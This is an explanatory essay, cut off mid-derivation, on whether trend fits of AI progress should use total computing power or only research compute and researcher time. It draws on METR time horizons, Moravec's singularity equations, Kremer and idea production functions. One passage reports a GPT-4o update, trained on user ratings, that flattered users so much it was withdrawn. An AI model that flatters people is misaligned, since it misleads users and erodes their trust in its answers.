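# Total compute or research effort: which inputs a measure of AI progress should count

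## What a trend fit of AI progress relates to what

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often rest on a trend fit. A forecaster plots an output, measurements of how good AI systems have become, against calendar time or an input, such as computing power or researchers. The forecaster then draws the line closest to the points and extends it beyond the last one.

Forecasters disagree about which input to count when fitting a trend to AI progress. Some count all the computing power ("compute") in use, while others count only the compute and researcher time used to find out how to build better systems. A simple calculation can show whether this choice changes a forecast, but to understand it, you first need to know what the two axes of the trend fit can represent.

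### Outputs

Most forecasts use the capability of the best available model as their output. The research organisation Epoch AI measures capability with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into a single score. Epoch estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models that never took the same test. Globaia, a site that charts the index, points out that the scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful, and old scores can shift by a few points when Epoch refits the index. Epoch finds that the best score among "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models.

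The time horizon is a more intuitive measure of the same thing. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the evaluation organisation METR, explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and times them, runs an AI model on the same tasks, and fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI system works. The model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

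Several people have warned against reading too much into the time horizon. METR itself calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, and a steady doubling time can hide uneven progress. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that extrapolated horizons greatly overstate what AI does on real research tasks inside companies. These warnings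 all concern the vertical axis, so choosing a better input would not address them.

Algorithmic progress, a different kind of output, means reaching the same performance with less compute because methods or data have improved. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) write it as a multiplier, A, on training compute, C, and let a model's capability depend on the product A × C. They estimate that A grows about 3.5-fold a year, so a performance that took 100 units of training compute one year would take about 29 the next. Algorithmic progress is closer to pure knowledge than the best model's capability is, because a developer can raise capability without new ideas by training a larger model, which leaves A unchanged.

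The third kind is a count of papers and patents. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) found that AI papers and patents have doubled about every ten years, while their index of benchmark results doubles every two and a half to three years. Counts go back many decades, but they give a trivial paper the same weight as a breakthrough.

### Fits against time and fits against an input

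When a trend fit plots AI capability against time, its slope is the speed of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a careful example. Epoch took four measures of capability and used least squares to fit eight candidate curves to each, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It then refitted each curve to the earlier data and checked how well it predicted the later points, mainly over the following six months. On three of the four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and a flatter one for the rest. Several upward-bending curves also predicted well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

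Forecasters usually fit the logarithm of a measure that grows by doubling, such as the time horizon, because this turns steady doubling into a straight line. The line has a slope (how fast the series doubles) and an intercept (how high it starts). Kwa and colleagues (2025), who introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, note that long-range forecasts are far more sensitive to the doubling rate than to constant factors, which change only the intercept. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months. If every measurement is too high by a factor of two, every forecast date moves by seven months, however distant the target. If the true doubling time is four months instead of seven, the date moves by thirty months for a target ten doublings away and by sixty months for one twenty doublings away.

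Slopes are also hard to settle, because they depend on the period and the tasks chosen. Using a revised set of tasks released in January, METR (2026) reported a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. On the older set, the figure since 2023 was 165 days. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how this affects forecasts. The 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and the forecaster predicted 24 to allow for a recent speed-up. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours early in the year, only two and a half months after the previous model.

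A fit against time also leaves out the cause of progress, so it works only while whatever drove the series keeps growing as before. Whitfill and colleagues therefore use an input in place of time. In their model, the time horizon grows in proportion to the compute that a developer uses to develop models, so if the growth of that compute halves, the growth of the horizon halves too. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, the model predicts that AI will complete tasks that take a person a month, at 50% reliability, in 2033. A plain extrapolation gives 2029. The 2033 result assumes that compute, not researchers' labour, limits algorithmic progress, but it shows that a forecast based on an input can respond when the growth of that input changes.

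### Inputs, from the widest to the narrowest

The possible definitions of "compute" are nested, and the broadest includes all computing. Douglas and Verstyuk built their input series from official US statistics on investment in computers and peripheral equipment, regardless of what the computers are used for.

AI chips make up part of the world's computing, and the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have only part of those chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip), of which perhaps 16 million were already running. Epoch's estimates, which it labels tentative, give OpenAI 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 10–15% of what was running worldwide. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside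 Google and Meta together probably had less than half. The likely users of the rest include recommender systems, smaller developers and models that anyone can download and run.

A frontier developer in turn divides its compute into deployment compute, which runs finished models for users, and R&D compute, which goes into developing models. According to Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, R&D compute covers experiments at various scales, the generation of artificial training data, models that the company never releases, and the final training runs that produce the released ones. Experiment compute, the narrowest measure, is R&D compute without the final training runs. It is still most of R&D compute. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, and 12% and 23% at the smaller Chinese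 companies Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year.

Researcher time is another input. Douglas and Verstyuk measure it as the number of people in the US who work as computer systems analysts or computer scientists. Research effort combines R&D compute and researcher time into one input. The two are becoming harder to separate because AI systems now do some research work, which uses compute but replaces or adds to what researchers do.

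A forecaster can count any input as a stock or a flow. A stock is the amount that exists at one moment, such as the chips installed at the end of 2025. A flow is the amount per period, such as the chips companies installed during 2025, or the calculations all installed chips performed that year. Stocks and flows can grow at different rates. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while new installations were 2.7 times those of 2024.

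Outputs, like inputs, can be yearly flows, such as patents, or levels built up over many years, such as the capability of the best model. Douglas and Verstyuk add up yearly investment in computing, subtract depreciation, and relate the resulting stock, together with the stock of researchers, to a flow of new results. They concede that this approach is awkward to apply to benchmark scores. If the stocks of computing and researchers both shrank for a year, their equation would predict that the best model got worse, even though people would still know how to build the old one.

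### When the choice of compute measure changes the slope

The research share, *s*, is R&D compute divided by the total compute of some stated whole: one company, the AI industry or the world. It follows from the definition that

R&D compute = *s* × total compute,

and that the growth factor of R&D compute is the growth factor of total compute times that of *s*. If total compute triples while *s* rises from 50% to 60%, then *s* has grown 1.2-fold and R&D compute has grown 3 × 1.2 = 3.6-fold.

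Now suppose that output depends on R&D compute alone, along a straight line on logarithmic axes with intercept *a* and slope *b*:

log(output) = *a* + *b* × log(R&D compute).

Putting the definition of *s* into this equation gives

log(output) = (*a* + *b* × log *s*) + *b* × log(total compute).

If *s* is constant, everything in the brackets is constant, so a fit against total compute has the same slope as a fit against R&D compute and differs only in its intercept. Since the slope governs long-range forecasts, even a forecaster convinced that only research counts can use total compute while *s* stays constant. Douglas and Verstyuk rely on this. Their statistics cover far more than AI research, but the free constant in their equation absorbs a constant overcount (they later doubt that the fraction was constant). Whitfill and colleagues make the same simplification within R&D compute when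 they assume that experiments and training each take a fixed share of it.

When *s* changes, the two slopes come apart. In the made-up example below, total compute triples every year and output doubles.

| Year | Total compute | R&D compute if *s* stays at 50% | R&D compute if *s* rises | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 (*s* = 50%) | 1 |
| 1 | 300 | 150 | 180 (*s* = 60%) | 2 |
| 2 | 900 | 450 | 648 (*s* = 72%) | 4 |

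The slope against total compute is log 2 / log 3, or 0.63. The slope against R&D compute is also 0.63 with a fixed share, but with the rising share it is log 2 / log 3.6, or 0.54. Both lines pass through every point, so the forecaster cannot use goodness of fit to decide which one to trust.

The two fits predict different output once the share stops rising. Suppose *s* stays at 72% from year 2 while total compute keeps tripling. The fit against total compute predicts that output will keep doubling each year, growing 32-fold over the next five years. The fit against R&D compute predicts growth of 1.8-fold a year, or about 20-fold over the same period. The share must stop rising at some point because *s* cannot exceed 100%, and a share that starts at 50% and grows 1.2-fold a year reaches that limit within four years.

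The same arithmetic applies at every level of these nested totals, so a research share means little until someone states what it is a share of. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold, so OpenAI's share of the world total has been rising by about a third each year. Fitting AI progress against world AI compute would therefore give a different slope from fitting it against OpenAI's compute, even if OpenAI never changed how it splits compute between research and deployment. The share can't keep rising at this rate, because it can't exceed 100%. Epoch calculates that if two leading developers start with a combined 20% of the world's AI compute and keep growing at that relative pace, they will use about 80% of it within five years.

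### Slopes and output elasticities

Economists describe the effect of one input by its output elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. Douglas and Verstyuk use an elasticity of 0.2 for compute and 0.8 for researchers. With these values, doubling compute while keeping the same staff raises output by about 15%, because 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15.

The slope of a fit on logarithmic axes is an elasticity only if no other input changed. Suppose that compute triples while the number of researchers grows by half. If the elasticities are 0.2 for compute and 0.8 for researchers, output rises 1.72-fold, and a fit against compute alone has a slope of about 0.5. This is two and a half times the true effect of compute, because the slope also includes the effect of the extra researchers. A forecaster who used it for a period in which compute grows and hiring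 stops would overestimate output. The dispute over which inputs to count is therefore as much about researchers as about the research share.

Those who count total compute plot AI progress against all the computing power of a company or of the industry, whatever it is used for. They think either that deployment compute also contributes to progress, or that total compute is the most reliable proxy for the compute that does contribute.

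Those who count research effort put only R&D compute and researcher time on the input axis. They regard deployment compute as a use of past progress and count it as an input only when its results feed back into research.

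## The case for counting total computing power

Computers help people design better computers. If they do so in proportion to their power, then knowledge grows faster when the world has more computing power, and total compute is the natural input to count. The roboticist Hans Moravec turned this idea into equations in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). The title refers to Vernor Vinge's argument that progress would become much faster once greater-than-human intelligence drove it.

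### Moravec's equations

Moravec uses two quantities: *W*, the world's knowledge, and *V*, the speed and memory of computers. He assumes that each equal step in knowledge multiplies *V* by the same factor, and he chooses units that remove all the constants:

*V* = exp(*W*).

He reasons that the gains from independent innovations multiply. One discovery might halve the calculations a task needs, another might double the calculations a given number of logic gates can perform, and a third might double the number of gates that fit in a given space. Together they would make computers eight times as powerful.

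What happens to *V* over time depends on who produces the knowledge. Moravec first supposes that a constant number of people work at a steady pace without help from computers:

d*W*/d*t* = 1, so *W* = *t* and *V* = exp(*t*).

This is ordinary Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. In these units *V* doubles every 0.69 units of time.

Now suppose that computers produce all the new knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed:

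d*W*/d*t* = *V* = exp(*W*).

Moving *W* to one side gives exp(−*W*) d*W* = d*t*. Integrating both sides gives −exp(−*W*) = *t*, if we choose *t* = 0 so that the constant of integration is zero. Rearranging gives the speed *V* = −1/*t*, where *t* is negative and rises towards zero. *V* rises from 0.1 to 1 between *t* = −10 and *t* = −1, reaches 10 at *t* = −0.1 and reaches 100 at *t* = −0.01. Each tenfold rise takes a tenth as long as the one before, so *V* passes every finite value before *t* = 0, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

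Moravec considers a mixture most realistic, in which people keep working at their steady pace and computers add to it:

d*W*/d*t* = 1 + *V*, which gives *V* = 1/(exp(−*t*) − 1).

Long before *t* = 0, this curve is almost the same as Moore's law, differing by less than 1% at *t* = −5. Computers contribute as much as people when *V* = 1, at *t* = −0.69, and the singularity follows one Moore's-law doubling time later. A forecaster who fitted a line to the early data, plotted against time, would have had almost no warning of the singularity.

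These equations have no term for the share of computing that goes into research. They would need one only if that share changed over time, because Moravec's choice of units would absorb a constant share, as the constant in a trend fit does.

### Weaker assumptions

Moravec himself thought *V* = exp(*W*) "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, and searching a growing body of knowledge may take more and more computation. He therefore tried weaker links between knowledge and computing. In one version, the speed of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to *W*, so the world's total compute is *W*². People still contribute at a constant rate, which gives d*W*/d*t* = 1 + *W*². The solution, *W* = tan(*t*), becomes infinite at *t* = π/2. Growth slowed to an ordinary exponential only when he weakened the link to *V* = *W*.

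Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, replaced the two quantities with one, *x*, whose growth rate is *x* raised to a power slightly above 1:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*^((*n*+1)/*n*), with *x* = 1 at the start.

The solution is *x* = (*n*/(*n* − *t*))^*n*, which becomes infinite at *t* = *n*. The singularity comes at *t* = 1 for an exponent of 2, *t* = 10 for an exponent of 1.1, and *t* = 100 for an exponent of 1.01. There is no singularity if the exponent is exactly 1. Forecasters could hardly distinguish 1.01 from 1 using real measurements of progress, so they could not infer from a good fit to past data which kind of growth to expect.

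The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil came to a milder conclusion in an appendix called *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). His *V* is computing power per unit of cost, and he assumes that it is simply proportional to knowledge. If knowledge in turn grows in proportion to *V*, both grow exponentially. Kurzweil then adds *N*, the resources that people devote to computing, and assumes that *N* grows exponentially too:

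d*W*/d*t* = *c* × *N* × *V*.

Since *V* is computing per unit of cost, *N* × *V* is total compute. The growth rate of *W* now grows exponentially, so *W* follows a double exponential, which rises faster and faster but is finite at every date. Kurzweil prefers this result partly because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a universe with finite matter and energy. He also thinks it matches the historical record. By his account, computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century and every year by the time he wrote.

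The weak point is the assumption that the resources *N* grow at a fixed rate, independent of knowledge. Sandberg questions this in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, since new knowledge makes the economy richer. If knowledge raised *N* even a little, the model would again predict a singularity.

### Finney's objection and the replies

In a November 1999 mailing list discussion of Moravec's equations, Hal Finney (1999) objected in *Re: Hans Moravec* that the growth of knowledge was unlikely to stay proportional to total computing power. He wrote that returns would diminish and that coordinating ever more computers and people would waste some of the effort.

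Billy Brown (1999), in a reply under the same heading, expected no diminishing returns for a long time. He compared making faster computers to making more efficient factories, where engineers have many ways around a physical limit, rather than to making faster aeroplanes, where they have few. He also thought automation would reduce coordination losses, because software would replace slow dealings between people. But his first point is about how fast computers can become, whereas Finney's was about how much knowledge each unit of computing yields, which could fall even if chips improved forever.

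In *Re: Hans Moravec*, the economist Robin Hanson (1999) complained that the whole exercise reinvented fifty years of research on economic growth. Economists usually assume diminishing returns to each input alone, he explained, but allow for increasing returns when all inputs grow together. In his example, the rate of progress is the product of all the inputs, each raised to a power below 1. If the inputs are computing and people, for instance, and each has a power of 0.6, doubling one raises the rate by 52%, while doubling both raises it by 130%.

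The effect of Finney's objection on a forecast depends on how computing power, *V*, grows with knowledge, *W*. Suppose knowledge grows at the rate *V*^β, where β is below 1 because returns diminish. If *V* = exp(*W*), there is a singularity for any positive β, because the rate is still an exponential of *W*. If *V* = *W*², there is a singularity only when β is above one half. If *V* = *W*, growth is slower than exponential. Diminishing returns can therefore change a forecast completely, but they give no reason to prefer one measure of compute over another, since a forecaster could apply the same β to R&D compute.

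### Kremer's test with whole populations

A measure of total computing power can also include human brains. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, quoted an argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that machines' share of the planet's computing power is so small as to be irrelevant once brains are included. By this measure, the total for most of history is the number of people, and an economist had already tested whether that number predicts progress.

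Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, treats everyone alive, not only researchers, as a possible source of ideas. The cost of inventing something doesn't depend on how many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people will make twice as many inventions, and everyone can use them all. Kremer notes that this requires the share of resources devoted to research to stay constant.

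In his model, technology therefore grows at a percentage rate proportional to population. He adds Thomas Malthus's assumption that population expands until income per person falls back to a fixed level, so better technology leads to more people rather than higher incomes. The percentage growth rate of population is then proportional to population itself, which is Moravec's equation with an exponent of 2.

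Kremer tested the prediction on estimates of world population going back a million years. Across 37 periods, each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more population growth per year, and the fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the model requires. Three other sets of historical estimates showed a similar pattern. The relationship broke down in the late twentieth century. At the 1980 population of 4.45 billion, the line implies growth of 2.3% a year, but actual growth was 1.8%. Kremer attributes this to people having fewer children once incomes are high enough.

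Kremer's second test used a natural experiment. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut several regions off from one another, and the larger ones started with more people. By 1500, the order of technological level matched the order of land area: the Old World came first, then the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. The chance of that order arising at random is 1 in 24. On tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the population had died out. The model was less accurate on population density. After Kremer set it to match the Old World, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, against an estimated 0.36.

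He also allowed for ideas getting harder to find. Combining the historical data with modern growth rates, he calculated that doubling the population slightly more than doubles the output of ideas, while doubling the stock of technology raises that output by only about a third. The population result is evidence against Finney's idea that returns to the total diminish, at least for people.

Kremer's result supports counting a total when its members have similar chances of contributing to progress. A farmer could improve a plough while using it, but a chip that answers a customer's question with a finished model contributes only if something from that conversation is used in research. The parallel therefore depends on how much developers learn from deployment.

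Two of Kremer's qualifications also apply to AI. He points out that Belgium is rich because it can use technology from everywhere, not because Belgians invented most of it. Likewise, if AI methods spread between companies, the total compute of the industry or the world should predict progress better than one company's total. He also warns that over short periods, changes in institutions may affect research output more than changes in population. AI developers have had large commercial products for only a few years, and over such a short period a shift in how they divide their compute could easily hide the effect of the total.

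### Records that go back decades

Total compute has a practical advantage because people have counted computers for a long time. Douglas and Verstyuk could use official investment statistics, and researchers have estimated the world's general-purpose computing capacity from 1986 to 2007, when it grew 58% a year. By contrast, Denain and Wu's figures on how AI developers use their R&D compute cover three companies for about a year each.

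Even the estimate of total computing power is uncertain. López and Hilbert (2012) explain in *Methodological and Statistical Background on The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate* that they measured communication by the information people actually transmitted, but computing by the maximum capacity of the installed machines. If people used a growing share of that capacity over those years, the number of calculations performed grew faster than the series shows.

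Total compute is easy to measure, but it can still be the wrong input. The size of the error depends on how much AI research's share of computing changed compared with the total. At 58% a year, world computing capacity grew about 15,000-fold between 1986 and 2007. If the research share had also risen tenfold, the slope of a fit against total compute would be about 24% too steep. Over three years in which total compute triples annually, merely doubling the share would produce nearly the same error. Total compute is therefore a reasonable input for a study of several decades but a risky one for a study of the last three years, the period most AI forecasts rely on.

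### Spillovers from other computing

AI researchers have long benefited from computers that other people paid for. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that AI systems improve at about the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. That hardware came from an industry with many other customers. Moravec describes how cheap, powerful workstations replaced chip designers' drafting boards, while the time needed to bring out a new generation of computers fell from two years to under nine months. Language models also depend on ordinary computing for their training text, which is available largely because people wrote and published it on computers for their own reasons.

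But R&D compute already reflects better hardware. When chips become cheaper, a laboratory with the same budget buys more of them, and its R&D compute rises. Also counting the rest of the world's computers would count the same benefit twice. Only spillovers that reach AI research by another route, such as text or software, justify a wider measure, and there is little reason to expect these to grow in proportion to the world's computing power.

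Moravec's own paper contains a good example against counting total compute. He estimated that the largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of the power needed to match a human brain. But he expected their owners to keep using them for physical simulations, which cheaper machines couldn't run, and concluded that AI research would have to wait until such power became affordable. A measure of total compute would include those supercomputers even while they did little for AI.

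### Learning from deployment

The best argument for including deployment compute is that developers learn from their users. People rate answers, correct them, and find faults that no test had covered. Developers can also save good answers and train the next model on them. Customers' payments also let developers buy more chips for research.

Computing does not automatically produce new knowledge. In his 1998 paper, Moravec expected big computers at the factory to train robots' programs, which the manufacturer would then copy into thousands of robots with modest processors. The copies would work but not learn. Similarly, running a language model with fixed weights for users produces new knowledge only if the developer collects data from that use and applies it later.

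Some developers train their models on feedback from users. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported in September 2025 that it was retraining its autocomplete model on whether users accepted the suggestions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users' acceptance rate was 28% higher. Training on feedback can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of an update to GPT-4o. The updated model flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company said it believed that this and other changes had weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check. OpenAI's tests had missed the problem and its users found it, so deployment was also useful for finding flaws.

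Neither case shows how much deployment contributes to training overall, and no leading developer appears to have published an estimate. Denain and Wu's accounts don't provide one either, because they record what the compute cost but not where the training data came from. A measure limited to R&D compute already includes the compute used to deliberately generate artificial training data.

It is still possible to work out how large the effect would have to be. Let λ be the research value of a unit of deployment compute relative to a unit of R&D compute, so that the useful input is

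R&D compute + λ × deployment compute.

With λ = 1 this is total compute, and with λ = 0 it is R&D compute alone. In the earlier made-up example, total compute grows ninefold in two years while the research share rises from 50% to 72%, so R&D compute grows 13-fold. With λ = 0.1, the useful input grows 12.2-fold, close to the growth of R&D compute. With λ = 0.5, it grows 10.3-fold, closer to the growth of total compute. In this example, total compute becomes the better measure when λ is above roughly one third, meaning that a unit of deployment compute is worth more than about a third as much to research as a unit of R&D compute.

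That seems unlikely for most of what deployed models do. Serving ten million people probably reveals more faults than serving one million, but fewer than ten times as many, because many users run into the same ones. If so, λ falls as deployment grows. λ could be higher for a product like Cursor's, where users clearly accept or reject every suggestion.

Revenue from deployment is one form of Sandberg's feedback from knowledge to resources, and it may be the main reason that R&D compute can keep growing, though investors can also pay for research chips. Once a company has spent the revenue on research chips, those chips are part of its R&D compute. A forecaster predicting next year's R&D compute should look at deployment revenue, but adding deployment compute to the input as well would count the revenue's effect twice.

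### Chips that can change jobs

A developer can often use the same chips to serve users today and run experiments tomorrow. On this view, total compute measures potential research effort, since managers can change how they split it between the two uses. In 1998, Moravec made a related point about general-purpose computers. They may need ten or more times the resources of a machine built for a single task, but their owners can reprogram them when the task changes, as it usually does in research.

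The research share cannot exceed 100%, so a company that spends half its compute on research can at most double its R&D compute by taking chips away from its users. The limit is much higher if we count all the compute in the world. OpenAI had perhaps 10–15% of the AI compute running at the end of 2025, so controlling all of it would have given the company roughly seven to ten times as much. But other companies own the rest of those chips and have their own uses for them.

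A developer that stops serving customers to free up chips for research loses the revenue that funds the research, and chips designed mainly for serving may be poor at training. Even though Moravec's supercomputers were general-purpose machines, their owners used them for work they valued more than AI.

Reassignable chips therefore matter more for forecasts than for explaining the past. Explaining past progress requires knowing how much compute developers used for research, because only the experiments they ran could have contributed to it. But a forecaster who thinks AI research might suddenly become much more valuable than serving users also needs to know total compute, since it limits how far R&D compute could jump before anyone builds more chips.

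## The case for counting only research-directed effort

Kremer treated everyone alive as a possible inventor. Most later growth economists distinguish people who produce new ideas from people who use existing ones. In their models, a worker who assembles computer chips adds to the economy's output, but only a researcher who designs a better chip adds to its knowledge. If AI development works the same way, the compute that serves users adds to output but not to knowledge, and a trend fit should leave it out.

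### The idea production function

The economist Paul Romer gave this approach its standard form in 1990. His central point was that any number of people can use an idea at once. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) illustrates this with the design of a chip. Once someone has invented the design, one factory or ten can use it, so extra factories produce more chips but no more designs. Similarly, a developer that has found a better training method can serve the resulting model to a thousand people or a hundred million. Serving more people takes more compute but doesn't change the method.

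In the simplest model that Jones describes, a fixed share of the workforce does research and everyone else makes goods. Only the researchers appear in the equation for new ideas. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) uses a version that also includes capital, such as laboratory equipment and computers, but counts only the fractions of capital and labour that go into research. It estimates from data on 151 computer-vision models that deep-learning research is about five times as capital-intensive as science and engineering research in the US. Research effort in AI should therefore include R&D compute as well as researchers' time, whatever their relative weights.

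The general equation is called the idea production function:

d*A*/d*t* = θ × *A*^φ × *R*^λ

- *A* is the stock of knowledge. For AI it could be the multiplier that measures algorithmic progress.
- d*A*/d*t* is the rate at which new knowledge appears.
- *R* is research effort.
- θ is a constant that sets the units.
- φ describes how existing knowledge affects research. If φ is positive, past discoveries help researchers make new ones. If it is negative, researchers have already found the easy ideas, and Jones compares them to people fishing in a pond with few fish left.
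- λ describes what happens when more people work at once. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the new ideas. If it is below 1, some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work. (This λ is unrelated to the earlier weight on deployment compute.)

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate of knowledge:

growth rate of *A* = θ × *R*^λ / *A*^(1−φ)

Romer assumed that φ equals 1, which removes *A* from the right-hand side. A constant number of researchers then produces constant growth, and a growing number makes growth speed up. Jones (1995) argued in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* that data from industrialised countries contradict this prediction. He proposed a modified model in which φ can be below 1, so steady growth needs ever more research.

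Suppose that λ is 1, φ is 0.5 and θ is 0.1, and that *A* and *R* both start at 1. Knowledge initially grows at 10% a year. By the time *A* reaches 4, the denominator has doubled, so researchers must double their original effort to keep growth at 10%. When *A* reaches 100, they need ten times the original effort. If effort grows by 5% a year, growth stays at 10% and *A* reaches 100 after 46 years. If effort stays at its original level, *A* takes 180 years to reach 100, by which time growth has fallen to 1% a year.

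In the long run, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/(1−φ) times the growth rate of *R*. The share of people who do research doesn't appear in this formula, so Jones concludes that moving more of the workforce into research raises the level of knowledge but not its long-run growth rate. In the example, doubling the research share once would eventually make *A* four times as large as it would otherwise have been. Growth would speed up while *A* rose to its new path and then return to its old rate. A forecaster who fitted a trend during that transition would overestimate long-run growth.

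### Effective researchers and Moore's law

To test these models, economists need a measure of research effort that covers decades. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, working paper 2017, final version 2020) builds one from research budgets. It divides each year's R&D spending by the average income of university-educated men in the US, which gives the number of "effective researchers", or skilled people the budget could have hired.

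There are good reasons to measure research effort by dividing a budget by a wage. Budgets also pay for equipment and materials, which a headcount would miss. Wages rise as technology improves, so a laboratory with the same staff spends more each year without doing more research. The measure also accounts for talent. If a laboratory runs out of excellent candidates and hires weaker ones at lower pay, they count for less in the total. An AI developer's budget would need a further correction because a dollar buys more computation each year.

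Bloom and colleagues applied the measure to Moore's law, using the R&D budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a steady growth rate of 35% a year, while research effort rose 18-fold. Each effective researcher in 2014 therefore contributed one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate as one in 1971, a decline of 6.8% a year. Across the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s without any lasting increase in productivity growth.

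Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, expresses these results in terms of the idea production function. If λ is 1, φ is about 0.8 for Moore's law and about −2 for the whole economy. The figure for Moore's law is consistent with the data, since chip density rose about 3-million-fold over the 43 years, and 3 million to the power of 1 − 0.8 is about 20, close to the 18-fold rise in effort.

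Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on Bloom and colleagues' work, calls it odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case. Chips are now tens of millions of times as dense as they were in the early 1970s, so it is hardly surprising that the next doubling takes more people. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", because with φ at 0.8, a researcher today adds far more transistors to a chip than a researcher in 1971 did, but a smaller percentage. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title. Their result still applies to AI forecasts that fit the logarithm of a measure, because a straight line on a logarithmic scale means constant percentage gains.

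### Counting AI researchers

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, applies the same reasoning to AI. It considers what would happen if AI systems could do all AI research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. Better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would improve the software further, but each improvement would be harder to find than the last.

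Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1, where *r* is the number of times software doubles in quality when accumulated research doubles. In Forethought's simplified example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, or two months. The same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If it takes six, they need three months, and progress slows down.

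Forethought drew on estimates that use the number of human researchers as a proxy for research effort. Epoch AI produced all but the last of these:

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8–2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

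The last estimate shows how the method works. The typical algorithm became 28% more efficient each year, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by roughly 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives the estimate of 4. Forethought warns that this figure rests on questionable assumptions, and that the average quality of image recognition researchers may have changed, which a headcount would not measure.

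A more serious problem is that computing power grew throughout these periods. Some of the progress that these estimates attribute to researchers may have come from running more experiments. Researchers may also have found easy improvements each time they reached a new scale of computing, which they could not do with fixed hardware. On the other hand, experiments need less compute as algorithms improve, and researchers can often learn from small ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

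After allowing for kinds of progress that the estimates missed, Forethought's best guess for *r* was about 1 to 4. It then lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2 because hardware would be fixed. This correction matters because much of the new range is below 1. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling of software takes 35% longer than the one before. If *r* is 3, each takes only 63% as long, so an initial doubling time of a month falls to 19 days, then 12, then under 8. A measure of research effort that leaves out experiment compute can therefore lead to the wrong answer to Forethought's main question.

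### The bias from a drifting research share

Total compute includes the experiments, but it also includes everything else. The error this causes can be worked out exactly. Take the earlier equation, log(output) = *a* + *b* × log(R&D compute), and suppose that the research share, *s*, changes as total compute, *K*, grows:

*s* = *c* × *K*^*h*

Here *c* is a constant and *h* measures the drift. If *h* is 0.2, the share rises by about 15% each time total compute doubles. R&D compute is *s* × *K*, which equals *c* × *K*^(1+*h*). Putting this into the earlier equation gives

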